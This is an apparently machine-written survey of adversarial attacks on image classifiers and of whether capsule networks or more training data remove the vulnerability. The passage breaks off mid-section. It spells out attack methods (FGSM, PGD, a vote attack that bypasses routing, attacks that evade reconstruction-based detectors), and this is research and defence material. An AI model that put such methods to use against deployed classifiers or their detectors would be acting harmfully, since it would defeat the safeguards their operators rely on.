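# How predictions that scale, data or new architectures would remove adversarial vulnerability in image classifiers fared

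## Adversarial examples, how robustness is measured, and why it was expected to improve

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "horse". The good ones are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose weights, often millions of them, are learned from labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately changed so that the network gets it wrong, while a person still sees the right answer. Researchers described such inputs for deep networks in 2013, and over the following decade many expected or hoped that the weakness would fade as datasets and networks grew, or as new architectures (ways of wiring a network) replaced old ones. It has only partly faded. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and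 colleagues, 2024) reports that on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the best accuracy is about 100% on unaltered pictures, while the paper's own record under attack is 74%.

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a Google network trained on the large ImageNet photo collection, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then added a pattern that looks like coloured static, scaled so that no pixel value changed by more than .007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though it labelled the pattern alone "nematode", with 8.2% confidence. *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article by Goodfellow for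 general readers, adds that the change is too small to be recorded in the 8-bit version of the picture used for publication.

Random noise of that size has almost no effect. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which gave adversarial examples their name, compared random noise with computed distortions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A network still got about half the digits right when random noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable, but it got none right under a computed distortion of about 0.06.

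### The attack as an optimisation problem

The attacker's changes to an image must be limited, since otherwise he could replace it with a picture of something else. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. Under the most common measure, written ℓ∞, ε is the most that any single pixel value may change. The usual choice for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, and for ImageNet it is 4/255. Another common measure, ℓ2, limits the overall (Euclidean) size of the change. The measure, the budget and the attacker's knowledge together make up the threat model. Most of the attacks discussed below are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's weights and can compute with them.

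Training pushes down a number called the loss, L, which is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. The attacker pushes the same number up. For a picture x with true label y and a network with weights θ, the task is to find the change δ that solves

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, ∇ₓL, gives for each pixel value the rate at which the loss rises as that value goes up. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) reads off only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the whole budget in that direction:

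x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The method requires one gradient computation. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, it made one of the tested networks misclassify 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

FGSM would find the exact maximum if the loss were a linear function of the picture. It isn't, so a stronger attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD):

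xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π clips the result back inside the budget. The first point is usually a random one within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different peaks, far apart from each other, but the peaks were all of nearly the same height. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, while granting that isolated higher peaks might exist.

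The same paper set out adversarial training as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over labelled pictures. The inner maximum is the attack. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network trains on the attacked pictures. In practice one attacks a batch of pictures with PGD, takes one training step on the results, and then attacks the next batch afresh, because the weights have changed. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, says that a training step computed at the worst-case picture also lowers the nested objective. Its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and Mądry and colleagues leaned on the observation that the loss did in fact go down.

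The inner attack has to be strong. Networks they trained with FGSM at a large budget became accurate on the narrow set of pictures FGSM produces but had no defence against PGD. Their CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD at 8/255 had a clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test pictures classified correctly) of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy (the share still classified correctly after an attack within the budget) was 56.1% against FGSM and 45.8% against twenty steps of PGD.

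One network thus has several robust accuracies. The ideal measure would be the share of pictures for which no change within the budget fools the network, but computing that exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main leaderboard, that running an attack gives only an upper bound on this share. A better attack can lower that bound but cannot raise it.

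### When a high score means a weak attack

A gradient attack can easily be made to fail without making the network any safer. A network's last layer produces one score per class, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand doesn't change their ranking, so every label stays the same. But the probability of the top class now rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient of the usual loss rounds to exactly 0, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

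Something close to this happens in real defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. A PGD-type attack on the usual loss only reduced accuracy to 79.67%, which made the defence look almost perfectly robust. Other attacks within the same budget reduced it to 40.22%, close to the 43.17% that Atzmon and colleagues had reported. Dividing the classifier's scores by a constant was enough to make plain PGD much more effective.

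This is called gradient masking. Gradient attacks fail because the gradients carry no useful information, but the adversarial examples still exist. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (2017), a post on the blog of cleverhans, a library of attack code, describes a simple way around it. The attacker feeds chosen pictures to the defended network, records the labels, trains a copy on the labelled pictures, and computes the attack on the copy. Many of the resulting pictures also fool the original network.

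In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that claimed white-box robustness, all accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They found that seven depended on broken gradients. Some of these defences inserted operations that have no derivative, so the attackers substituted a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Others added randomness, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. A few ran the image through a long optimisation loop in which gradients vanish or explode, and the attackers avoided this with a change of variables. The attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training still had 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

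Athalye and colleagues also listed five symptoms of masking:

- one-step attacks beat iterative ones;
- attacks without access to the weights beat attacks with it;
- an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients find none;
- a larger budget does not help the attacker.

They warned that the list might miss cases. Researchers nevertheless began treating a pass on all five checks as proof that a defence did not obfuscate gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticised this practice for the same reason.

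Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. The first uses the usual loss, and the second uses a loss that doesn't change when the classifier's scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients and keeps the ones that help. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. For all but one of 49 defences without a random component, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One defence, by Pang and colleagues, kept 89.48% accuracy under the first version of PGD and 0% under the second.

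A defence by Xiao and colleagues (2020) shows why the battery needs different kinds of attack. Each layer of their network keeps only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. They intended this to make the gradient useless to an attacker, because a tiny change in the picture changes which values survive. They reported 52.4% robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's test, FAB, which relies on gradients, did not lower the accuracy at all, but Square Attack alone lowered it to 20.44%, and the four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%.

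Someone can still build a defence, knowingly or not, on which all four attacks in a fixed battery do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from recent top conferences, including the one by Xiao and colleagues. Almost all had been evaluated with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen using only known tools, and found that most added no robustness. Often the original evaluators had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had maximised a loss whose maximum need not be a misclassified picture, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed to find one. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

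Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack only as a minimum test for any new defence. A low score shows that a defence is not robust. A high score is good evidence of robustness for a conventionally built, adversarially trained network, but rather weak evidence for anything with an unusual component. Athalye and colleagues note that robustness is harder to prove than to disprove, because a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

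### Robustness to attack and robustness to natural change

People also call a network "robust" if it stays accurate under natural distribution shift, where the test pictures differ from the training pictures in ways that nobody designed to fool the network, such as sketches in place of photographs, blur or odd viewpoints. RobustBench keeps separate tables for one such family, common corruptions. The evaluators apply each type of corruption at several strengths and average the accuracy. The corruptions are plainly visible, and nobody picks the most harmful one for each picture, whereas an attack score is based on the worst change anyone could find for each picture.

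Progress on the average case need not carry over to the worst case. In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on digits with random noise of the same size as the perturbations in their attack, FGSM. The attack made an ordinary network err on 89.4% of digits, and the noise-trained networks err on 86.2% and 90.4%. Random noise points in no particular direction, so its effects on the network's internal sums mostly cancel, and training on it hardly exposes the network to changes in the direction the attack uses.

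Goodfellow concedes in his article that adversarial examples are very unlikely to occur by accident, so how much they matter is open to question. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found it unclear how errors on slightly perturbed pictures are a different kind of security problem from a classifier's other errors. Their doubt is about practical importance and doesn't affect the measurements.

### What the early explanations implied about a cure

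Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples lie in extremely low-probability "pockets" of input space. A test set would almost never contain such an example, but the pockets would be so densely scattered that almost every picture is close to one, much as every real number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the analogy leaves out the mechanism. A rule can treat rational and irrational numbers differently, but the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. The 2013 paper had only pointed to the high non-linearity of deep networks as a possible cause.

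If the pockets explanation were right, collecting more ordinary pictures should help very little, since they almost never land in a pocket. Szegedy and colleagues proposed searching for the pockets and mixing freshly made adversarial examples into the training set. On MNIST, this brought a small network's test error on unaltered digits below 1.2%, against about 1.3% with dropout, a standard technique for better generalisation. They also suggested penalising how strongly each layer can amplify a small change, again to improve generalisation.

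Another result fits badly with any simple hope that more data would remove adversarial vulnerability. Researchers split the MNIST training digits into two halves, trained a network on each, and built adversarial examples against the first network. When the perturbations were enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second network misclassified 43% of these examples, compared with under 3% of images with random noise of the same size. If the blind spots came from accidents of one training sample, a network trained on different digits should have had different ones.

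Goodfellow and colleagues explained this overlap by arguing that networks are too linear, the opposite of the earlier non-linearity explanation. Take a single unit that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, w·x. If an attacker changes the input by η, the sum changes by w·η. The worst η within the budget is ε · sign(w), which moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the sum. With n input values and weights of average size m, the sum grows by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of values even though the budget per value stays fixed. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at ε = .007 the sum shifts by about 1,050 times the size of an average weight. Engineers deliberately build modern networks from nearly linear parts because these are easy to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this gives the networks the same weakness.

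On this account, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and the direction of the change matters most. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, which would explain why they share weaknesses. The account also explains why several obvious remedies failed. An ensemble of twelve networks still misclassified 91.1% of attacked digits, and a network trained to model the pictures as well as their labels misclassified 97.5%. One strongly non-linear type, the radial basis function (RBF) network, misclassified 55.4%, with an average confidence of only 1.2% in its mistakes. But it was too weak to be much use as a classifier, and deeper versions were hard to train.

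Still, the paper is fairly hopeful. A theorem on universal approximation says that a network with one hidden layer of sufficient size can represent essentially any function, including one that resists attack, whereas a purely linear classifier cannot. Goodfellow and colleagues were clear that the theorem does not say training will find such a function, and that the training procedure must somehow ask for it. When they asked, by training on FGSM examples with a wider network, the error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. (The attack was FGSM again, so by later standards the second figure is generous.)

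Mądry and colleagues argued that robustness was limited by capacity, roughly the complexity of the functions a network can represent. A straight line might separate two groups of points on a sheet of paper. If each point grows into a small square, representing all the pictures within the budget, the line cuts through some of the squares, and only a more crooked boundary keeps the groups apart. A robust classifier should therefore need a larger network than an accurate one, and their experiments with wider networks supported this. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) disputed the inference, arguing that the published robust networks were not using the capacity they already had and that surplus capacity was a liability.

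### A narrow defect or a general failure

Two broader views of adversarial examples underlie these technical explanations. One, the narrow-defect view, is that they are a technical flaw in particular perception systems that better engineering will remove. The other, the general-failure view, is that they are a symptom of a general gap between what a model learns and what its makers meant it to learn. Early researchers did not always hold just one of these views. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade, because they work on natural pictures without having learned the concepts behind them. On the same page, they called the discovery of this flaw an opportunity to fix it.

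On the narrow-defect view, robust accuracy should approach clean accuracy once the faulty component is gone, possibly as a by-product of ordinary progress. If the fault lies in convolution, the sliding-filter operation used in most image networks in those years, then a network without convolution should largely escape it. On the general-failure view, training with more pictures and more weights under the same objective should raise clean accuracy but leave the network vulnerable to white-box attack, whatever its architecture. Robustness should improve when the training objective includes an attack, and mostly against that kind of attack. Neither set of predictions is very precise, because a narrow defect can still take decades to repair, and a network that resists every change of 8/255 may have learned the task wrongly in ways that such tests don't detect.

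The optimistic prediction about network size was quite firm. Mądry and colleagues wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach" and, though they called their CIFAR-10 result far from satisfactory, said they believed that larger networks trained along the same lines would improve it. Their forecast depended on adversarial training as well as size. Goodfellow and colleagues were more tentative, writing that better optimisation methods may one day make it possible to train more non-linear, more resistant networks. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) described adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that researchers could address in the short term, though it also called fixes difficult.

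The hope that more data would help is mostly implied. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists "too few training examples" among the explanations then in circulation, which suggests more data as a remedy but does not predict that it would work. The papers of 2013 to 2017 could make no predictions about vision transformers, which relate patches of a picture by attention instead of convolution, or about CLIP, OpenAI's 2021 model trained to match pictures with captions, because neither existed yet. One can only infer an expectation from those papers' reasoning: if vulnerability comes from near-linear parts, or from training on bare labels, then a model that differs in that respect should be more robust.

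## Capsule networks

Capsule networks were an early test of whether convolution causes adversarial vulnerability. Geoffrey Hinton's group at Google Brain published one version in 2017 and another in 2018. *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018), which introduced the second version, also made a claim about adversarial examples.

### How capsules work

A unit in an ordinary network outputs one number, roughly how strongly some feature is present. A capsule is a group of units that together describe one thing, such as a wheel or a whole car. In the 2018 version each capsule has an activation, which is the probability that the thing is there, and a 4×4 matrix called its pose, which can encode how the thing is placed relative to the viewer. A capsule i for a part multiplies its pose Mᵢ by a learned matrix Wᵢⱼ to predict the pose of a larger object j:

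Vᵢⱼ = Mᵢ Wᵢⱼ.

A part's prediction of the whole's pose is called its vote. If a wheel and a windscreen belong to the same car, their votes for the car's pose should nearly match. When the camera moves, the pixels change in complicated ways, but the poses of the parts and the whole change together, so the votes still agree.

A procedure called routing detects this agreement. It begins by assigning every part equally to all candidate objects. For each object, it then computes the mean and spread of the votes, shifts weight towards the votes near the mean, and repeats, usually three times. Stray votes end up with little weight, and an object's capsule becomes active if the votes form a tight cluster.

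Hinton and colleagues did not explain why this should help against an attacker, but they stressed that an ordinary unit compares its input with a fixed set of learned weights, while a capsule compares several incoming predictions with each other. If attacks work by adding up many tiny changes, as Goodfellow's linear account holds, faking an object in a capsule network looks harder, because the changes would have to move many predictions to the same place in a sixteen-dimensional space. Later in 2018, the same three researchers noted in *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) that adversarial examples exist even for networks with random weights. They reasoned that learning is not the cause and that convolutional architectures are "inherently fragile".

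### The 2018 claim

The abstract of the 2018 paper reports that the capsule network showed "far more resistance" to white-box attacks than a baseline convolutional network. The test used smallNORB, a set of greyscale stereo photographs of toys in five classes. The capsule network was already more accurate on unaltered images, with an error rate of 1.8% against the baseline's 5.2%, and it had about a fourteenth as many weights.

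Hinton and colleagues attacked both networks with FGSM and with the Basic Iterative Method, which applies FGSM in several smaller steps and is closely related to PGD. At equal perturbation sizes, the convolutional network lost much more accuracy. Under untargeted FGSM, its accuracy fell well below chance (20% with five classes), while the capsule network's never did. However, a good white-box attack with a large perturbation should push any undefended classifier below chance, so the capsule network's result could also mean that the attack was failing.

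They did check whether the apparent robustness came from numerical instability in computing the gradient. Brendel and Bethge had shown in 2017 that this can happen, in a comment on a defence billed as biologically inspired, whose gradients were 16 orders of magnitude too small. The capsule network's gradients were only two orders of magnitude smaller than the baseline's, and fewer of their entries were exactly zero, so vanishing gradients are an unlikely explanation. But FGSM uses only the direction of the gradient, and the check doesn't show that this direction was useful.

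The last experiment contradicted the claim. The team computed adversarial examples on one convolutional network, then tested the capsule network and a second convolutional network on them. The capsule network did not do noticeably better than the second convolutional network. In *DARCCC*, the team wrote that capsule networks were as vulnerable as convolutional networks to such black-box attacks.

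### Four attacks on four datasets

In *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019) made a broader comparison, training a capsule network of the 2017 type and a convolutional network on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10. On each dataset, the two networks' clean accuracies differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 they were 88.21% and 88.22%.

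None of their four attacks had a fixed budget. Three searched for a small change that fools the network on a given picture, and the size of that change was the measure of robustness:

- The Carlini-Wagner attack uses an optimiser to find a small change that produces a chosen wrong label.
- The boundary attack uses no gradients. It starts from a heavily altered picture that the network already gets wrong and walks at random back towards the original, staying on the wrong side of the boundary.
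- DeepFool treats the network as linear near the picture, steps to the nearest boundary, and repeats.
- The universal attack builds a single pattern that works on many pictures at once, and stops when accuracy falls below 50%.

The table gives the average Euclidean size of the changes, with the convolutional network first and the capsule network second. A larger number means the network was harder to fool.

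| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary | DeepFool | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 / 1.82 | 3.07 / 3.26 | 1.07 / 2.02 | 6.71 / 11.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.51 / 0.50 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 0.31 / 0.55 | 2.61 / 5.31 |
| SVHN | 0.67 / 0.60 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 2.46 / 8.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 1.38 / 0.72 | 0.23 / 0.16 | 2.45 / 2.70 |

Capsule networks do better in nine of the sixteen comparisons, so the table alone is little evidence that they are worse. Michels and colleagues concluded that capsule networks are not more robust in general and that it is hard to say which design is more vulnerable.

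The DeepFool column probably overstates the robustness of capsule networks, though. DeepFool accepts any wrong label, while the Carlini-Wagner attack had to produce a randomly chosen one, so DeepFool should need smaller changes. It did on the convolutional networks, for every dataset. On the capsule networks, it needed larger changes than Carlini-Wagner on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, so it missed smaller changes that would have worked. The boundary attack doesn't rely on gradients, so bad gradients can't weaken it, and under this attack the capsule network was easier to fool than the convolutional network on every dataset except MNIST.

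### Attacking the votes

In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) designed an attack specifically for capsules. They put a capsule layer on top of ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, and compared the result with plain ResNet-18. The two had similar clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 92.80% and 92.18%.

Their capsules were of the 2017 type, in which a capsule outputs a vector and the vector's length stands for the probability of a class. Each of 1,024 low-level capsules uᵢ casts a vote ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼuᵢ for each class j, and the output for the class is

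vⱼ = g( Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûᵢⱼ ).

The function g squashes the vector to a length below 1 without changing its direction. Routing sets the weights cᵢⱼ, and each round raises the weights of the votes that point the same way as the current vⱼ.

The obvious attack is to run PGD on the lengths of the output vectors, which means computing gradients back through every round of routing. At a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, this left the capsule network with 17.3% robust accuracy and the plain ResNet with none. The vote attack leaves routing out of the calculation. It replaces the weighted sum with a plain average of the N votes,

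g( (1/N) Σᵢ ûᵢⱼ ),

and runs PGD on the length of that. The complete network, routing included, then classifies the resulting picture. Robust accuracy fell to 4.83%. On SVHN it fell from 34.82% to 8.11%.

Both attacks search the same set of images and target the same network, so the first attack could have found the images that reduced accuracy to 4.83%. Because it missed them, its figure of 17.3% overestimated the network's accuracy under attack. Gu and colleagues conjecture that it missed them because the routing rounds mask gradients, which is consistent with the fact that removing routing from the attack was enough to strengthen it.

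They also found that, under the ordinary attack, the output vector for the true class ended up nearly at right angles to most of its votes, so those votes hardly counted. The votes for the leading wrong class grew longer, and routing gave them more weight, although it was supposed to discard votes that don't fit.

The capsule network's remaining 4.83% is above the ResNet's zero. Gu and colleagues declined to call this an advantage, because the capsule network has more weights and they expected better attacks to lower the figure further. Adversarial training removed most of the difference. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained ResNet had 43.91% robust accuracy, and the capsule network had 43.65% under the vote attack. The capsule network's clean accuracy was lower, at 75.0% against the ResNet's 79.45%. Adding the vote attack to the training raised the capsule network's robust accuracy only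 to 44.12%. On SVHN, the capsule network stayed slightly behind the ResNet even with the vote attack added to its training.

### Evidence in favour of capsules

Some later work still found capsules more robust. In *Self-Routing Capsule Networks* (2019), Hahn, Pyeon and Kim replaced routing by agreement with a small network in each capsule that decides where its output goes. They reported better resistance to white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and smallNORB. If that result holds, agreement between votes was not what made capsules resistant.

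Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023) make the most detailed case for capsule networks in *RobCaps*, which compares DeepCaps, a deeper capsule network, with the convolutional ResNet20. On CIFAR-10, a PGD attack with a budget of 0.005 left DeepCaps with 37.49% accuracy and ResNet20 with 1.41%. On German traffic signs, with a budget of 0.02, the figures were 50.35% and 18.99%. On MNIST, ResNet20 did far better, keeping 86.78% accuracy at a budget of 0.05 while DeepCaps kept 1.20%. Marchisio and colleagues conclude that capsules help on harder datasets, but Michels and colleagues had found nearly the opposite pattern, with capsules doing best on MNIST and worst on CIFAR-10.

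The Carlini-Wagner attack always fooled every network tested on CIFAR-10, but it needed a larger average change for DeepCaps (0.34) than for a convolutional network of the same depth (0.23) or ResNet20 (0.12). But the attack ran for at most five iterations on CIFAR-10, and a longer search might have found smaller changes. The PGD attack's budget was only about a sixth of the usual 8/255, and neither attack bypassed the routing.

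But masking by routing can't explain the whole advantage. When Marchisio and colleagues cut routing to a single round, which amounts to switching it off, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an even larger change to CIFAR-10 images, 0.46 instead of 0.34. They concluded that routing adds little robustness and attributed the advantage to the capsules' layered features. I think this result is real but modest. Some capsule networks are probably harder to attack with very small image changes than some convolutional networks of similar clean accuracy.

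Newer capsule papers have not always used stronger tests. *MSPCaps* (2025) reports "exceptional stability" for its largest model on CIFAR-10 based on FGSM and ten steps of the Basic Iterative Method, the same two attacks used in 2018.

The title of *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) is broader than its experiments, which cover shifted and distorted digits, overlapping digits, and how compactly a network represents its input. On adversarial robustness, Gu, Tresp and Hu say only that the race between attacks and defences makes a solid conclusion difficult. Their results on distorted digits still show why the choice of baseline matters. The original capsule network scored 79%, against 66% for the convolutional network its inventors had chosen for comparison, but a simple convolutional network that averages its features over the whole image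 scored 94.11%.

### Detecting attacks by redrawing the picture

Hinton's group meanwhile tried to use capsules to detect attacks instead of resisting them. Their capsule networks included a second network, trained to reconstruct the input from the pose of the winning capsule. If an attacker gets a 4 classified as a 3, the reconstruction should look more like a 3 and match the input poorly. *DARCCC* flags any image whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, set so that 5% of unaltered images are also flagged.

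*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) also introduced an attack designed to evade its own detector. Each step of the attack first pushes the image towards a wrong label and then adjusts it to reduce the reconstruction error. On MNIST, the detector caught every successful attack by ordinary PGD, but 37.9% of attempts with the new attack both fooled the capsule network and escaped detection. On SVHN, 97.5% did. Convolutional networks with the same kind of detector did worse, at 87.7% on MNIST and 99.5% on SVHN. Gu, Wu and Tresp later combined this method with their vote attack and raised the undetected share on Fashion-MNIST from 78.2% to 86.1%.

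The defenders replied that many of the undetected pictures had come to look like the wrong class to people too, and so were no longer adversarial examples. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) aimed to push attacks into producing such pictures. They added two more detectors and trained the network so that its redrawn picture would receive the same label as the original. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, 28.9% of attacks designed against the full system got through undetected, compared with about 98% for each of two earlier detectors. That figure comes from the defenders' own attack, a kind of evidence that Tramèr and colleagues found unreliable in many other defences.

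They then asked people to label SVHN pictures altered by up to 16/255. Of the black-box attacks that fooled the capsule network undetected, people gave 69.7% the attacker's target label, compared with 14.3% for attacks on an ordinary convolutional network. This is the best evidence that a capsule system had learned something closer to what people see, though agreement through repeated routing can't explain it, because the SVHN network used only one round of routing. The effect was weaker on the more complex pictures in CIFAR-10, where the altered images did not reliably resemble the attacker's target class.

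## More training data

Some researchers kept ordinary convolutional networks and asked whether the training sets were too small. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gave this idea its main theoretical support. The paper started from experiments with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the trained network classified nearly all of its training pictures correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test pictures. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was about 90%, with only a small gap between training and test digits. The CIFAR-10 network's robustness did not carry over to new pictures. This is a form of overfitting, and the usual remedy for overfitting is more data.

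### The theorem about two Gaussian clouds

Schmidt and colleagues proved their theorem for an artificial problem with two classes. Each example is a list of d numbers. Its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the example itself is

x = y·θ + noise.

θ is a fixed list of numbers that the learner doesn't know. Its Euclidean length is √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, so the examples form two round clouds, one centred on θ and the other on −θ. The theorem allows σ to grow in proportion to d^¼, which makes any one coordinate a very poor guide to the label when d is large.

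One labelled example (x, y) is still enough for high clean accuracy. The learner computes w = y·x and labels each new example by the sign of w·x. With high probability, this rule misclassifies at most 1% of new examples. Each entry of w is mostly noise, but when w·x sums over many coordinates, the noise largely cancels while the signal adds up.

An attacker who can move every coordinate by ε stops the noise from cancelling. As in Goodfellow's linear account, the attacker moves each coordinate against the sign of the matching entry of w, so every entry adds to the attack, including those that are pure noise. The true signal contributes about d to the sum w·x. The entries of w are about σ in size, so the attack subtracts about εσd and succeeds once ε exceeds roughly 1/σ.

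More examples help by averaging out the noise. If w is the mean of n labelled examples, the noise in each entry shrinks by a factor of √n, and the attack takes away only about εσd/√n. The classifier withstands the attack if n is larger than about ε²σ². Since σ² grows like √d, the number of examples needed grows like ε²√d, while clean accuracy still needs only one example.

The harder half of the theorem is that no other method does much better. If

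n ≤ c · ε²√d / log d,

for a certain constant c, then every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is practically a coin toss. This holds for any type of model and any amount of computing power. The proof gives the attacker the same n examples as the learner. From them he computes the best available guess at θ, which is a shrunken average of the examples. When n is small, every entry of this guess is smaller than ε, so he can subtract the whole guess from new positive examples and add it to new negative ones. As far as anyone can tell from the n examples, both classes now come from the same cloud around the origin. The attacker needs only one perturbation per class, and it works against every algorithm, which fits the finding that adversarial examples transfer between networks.

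### The theorem at the size of a CIFAR-10 picture

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55. If robust learning required more pictures by that factor, it would need about 2.8 million instead of 50,000. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values, which would multiply the requirement by another seven.

The theorem doesn't support such figures. Its appendix gives explicit constants for noise of up to d^¼/32, or 0.23 at this dimension. At the largest budget it covers, ε = ¼, the stated requirement of 64ε²√d is 222 examples. But this formula simplifies a longer bound, which shows that one example is enough for the same values. The lower bound is far less than one example. So at CIFAR-10's dimension and this noise level, the theorem establishes no gap between clean and robust learning. The units don't match either, because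 ε is measured against the entries of θ rather than on a pixel scale. Only the growth rate could apply to photographs, and only if they resemble the Gaussian clouds in the relevant respects.

### Smaller training sets

The same paper's experiments are better evidence about real images. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. For each subset size and test perturbation budget, they kept the best result over several network sizes and training perturbation budgets, so that the results would depend more on the dataset than on any one network.

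On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack required many more training images than reaching the same accuracy on unaltered images. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough to show where both accuracies level off, and accuracy on unaltered images stopped rising well before accuracy under attack did.

The number of images needed to train a robust network also depends on the kind of image. In a second artificial problem, every feature is either +1 or −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer value removes any attack with ε below 1, and one example is again enough. When the team added a similar step to a network for MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, the network needed far fewer training images to become robust. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

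Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. Other researchers took this as a reason to collect more images. But a lower bound shows only that too few examples guarantee failure, not that many would guarantee success on photographs. Schmidt and colleagues also noted that the bound might not apply to real images, because these may be less noisy than the Gaussian clouds it assumes, or because a network's design may already contain useful information about them.

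The artificial Gaussian problem also differs from practice in how the classifier learns. Its robust classifier is a plain average, computed without attacks during training, so data alone make it robust. In the image experiments, networks trained against the largest attack had the best robust accuracy at almost every attack size used in testing. The theorem therefore did not establish whether more images would make an ordinarily trained network more robust.

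### Unlabelled images

Labelled pictures are expensive, and in 2019 several groups independently found that robust training could use unlabelled ones. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, gave the reason as an inequality:

robust error ≤ clean error + instability,

where instability is the share of pictures whose predicted label the attacker can change within the budget. Only the clean error requires knowing the right answer. A network can learn to keep its label stable on any relevant picture, labelled or not.

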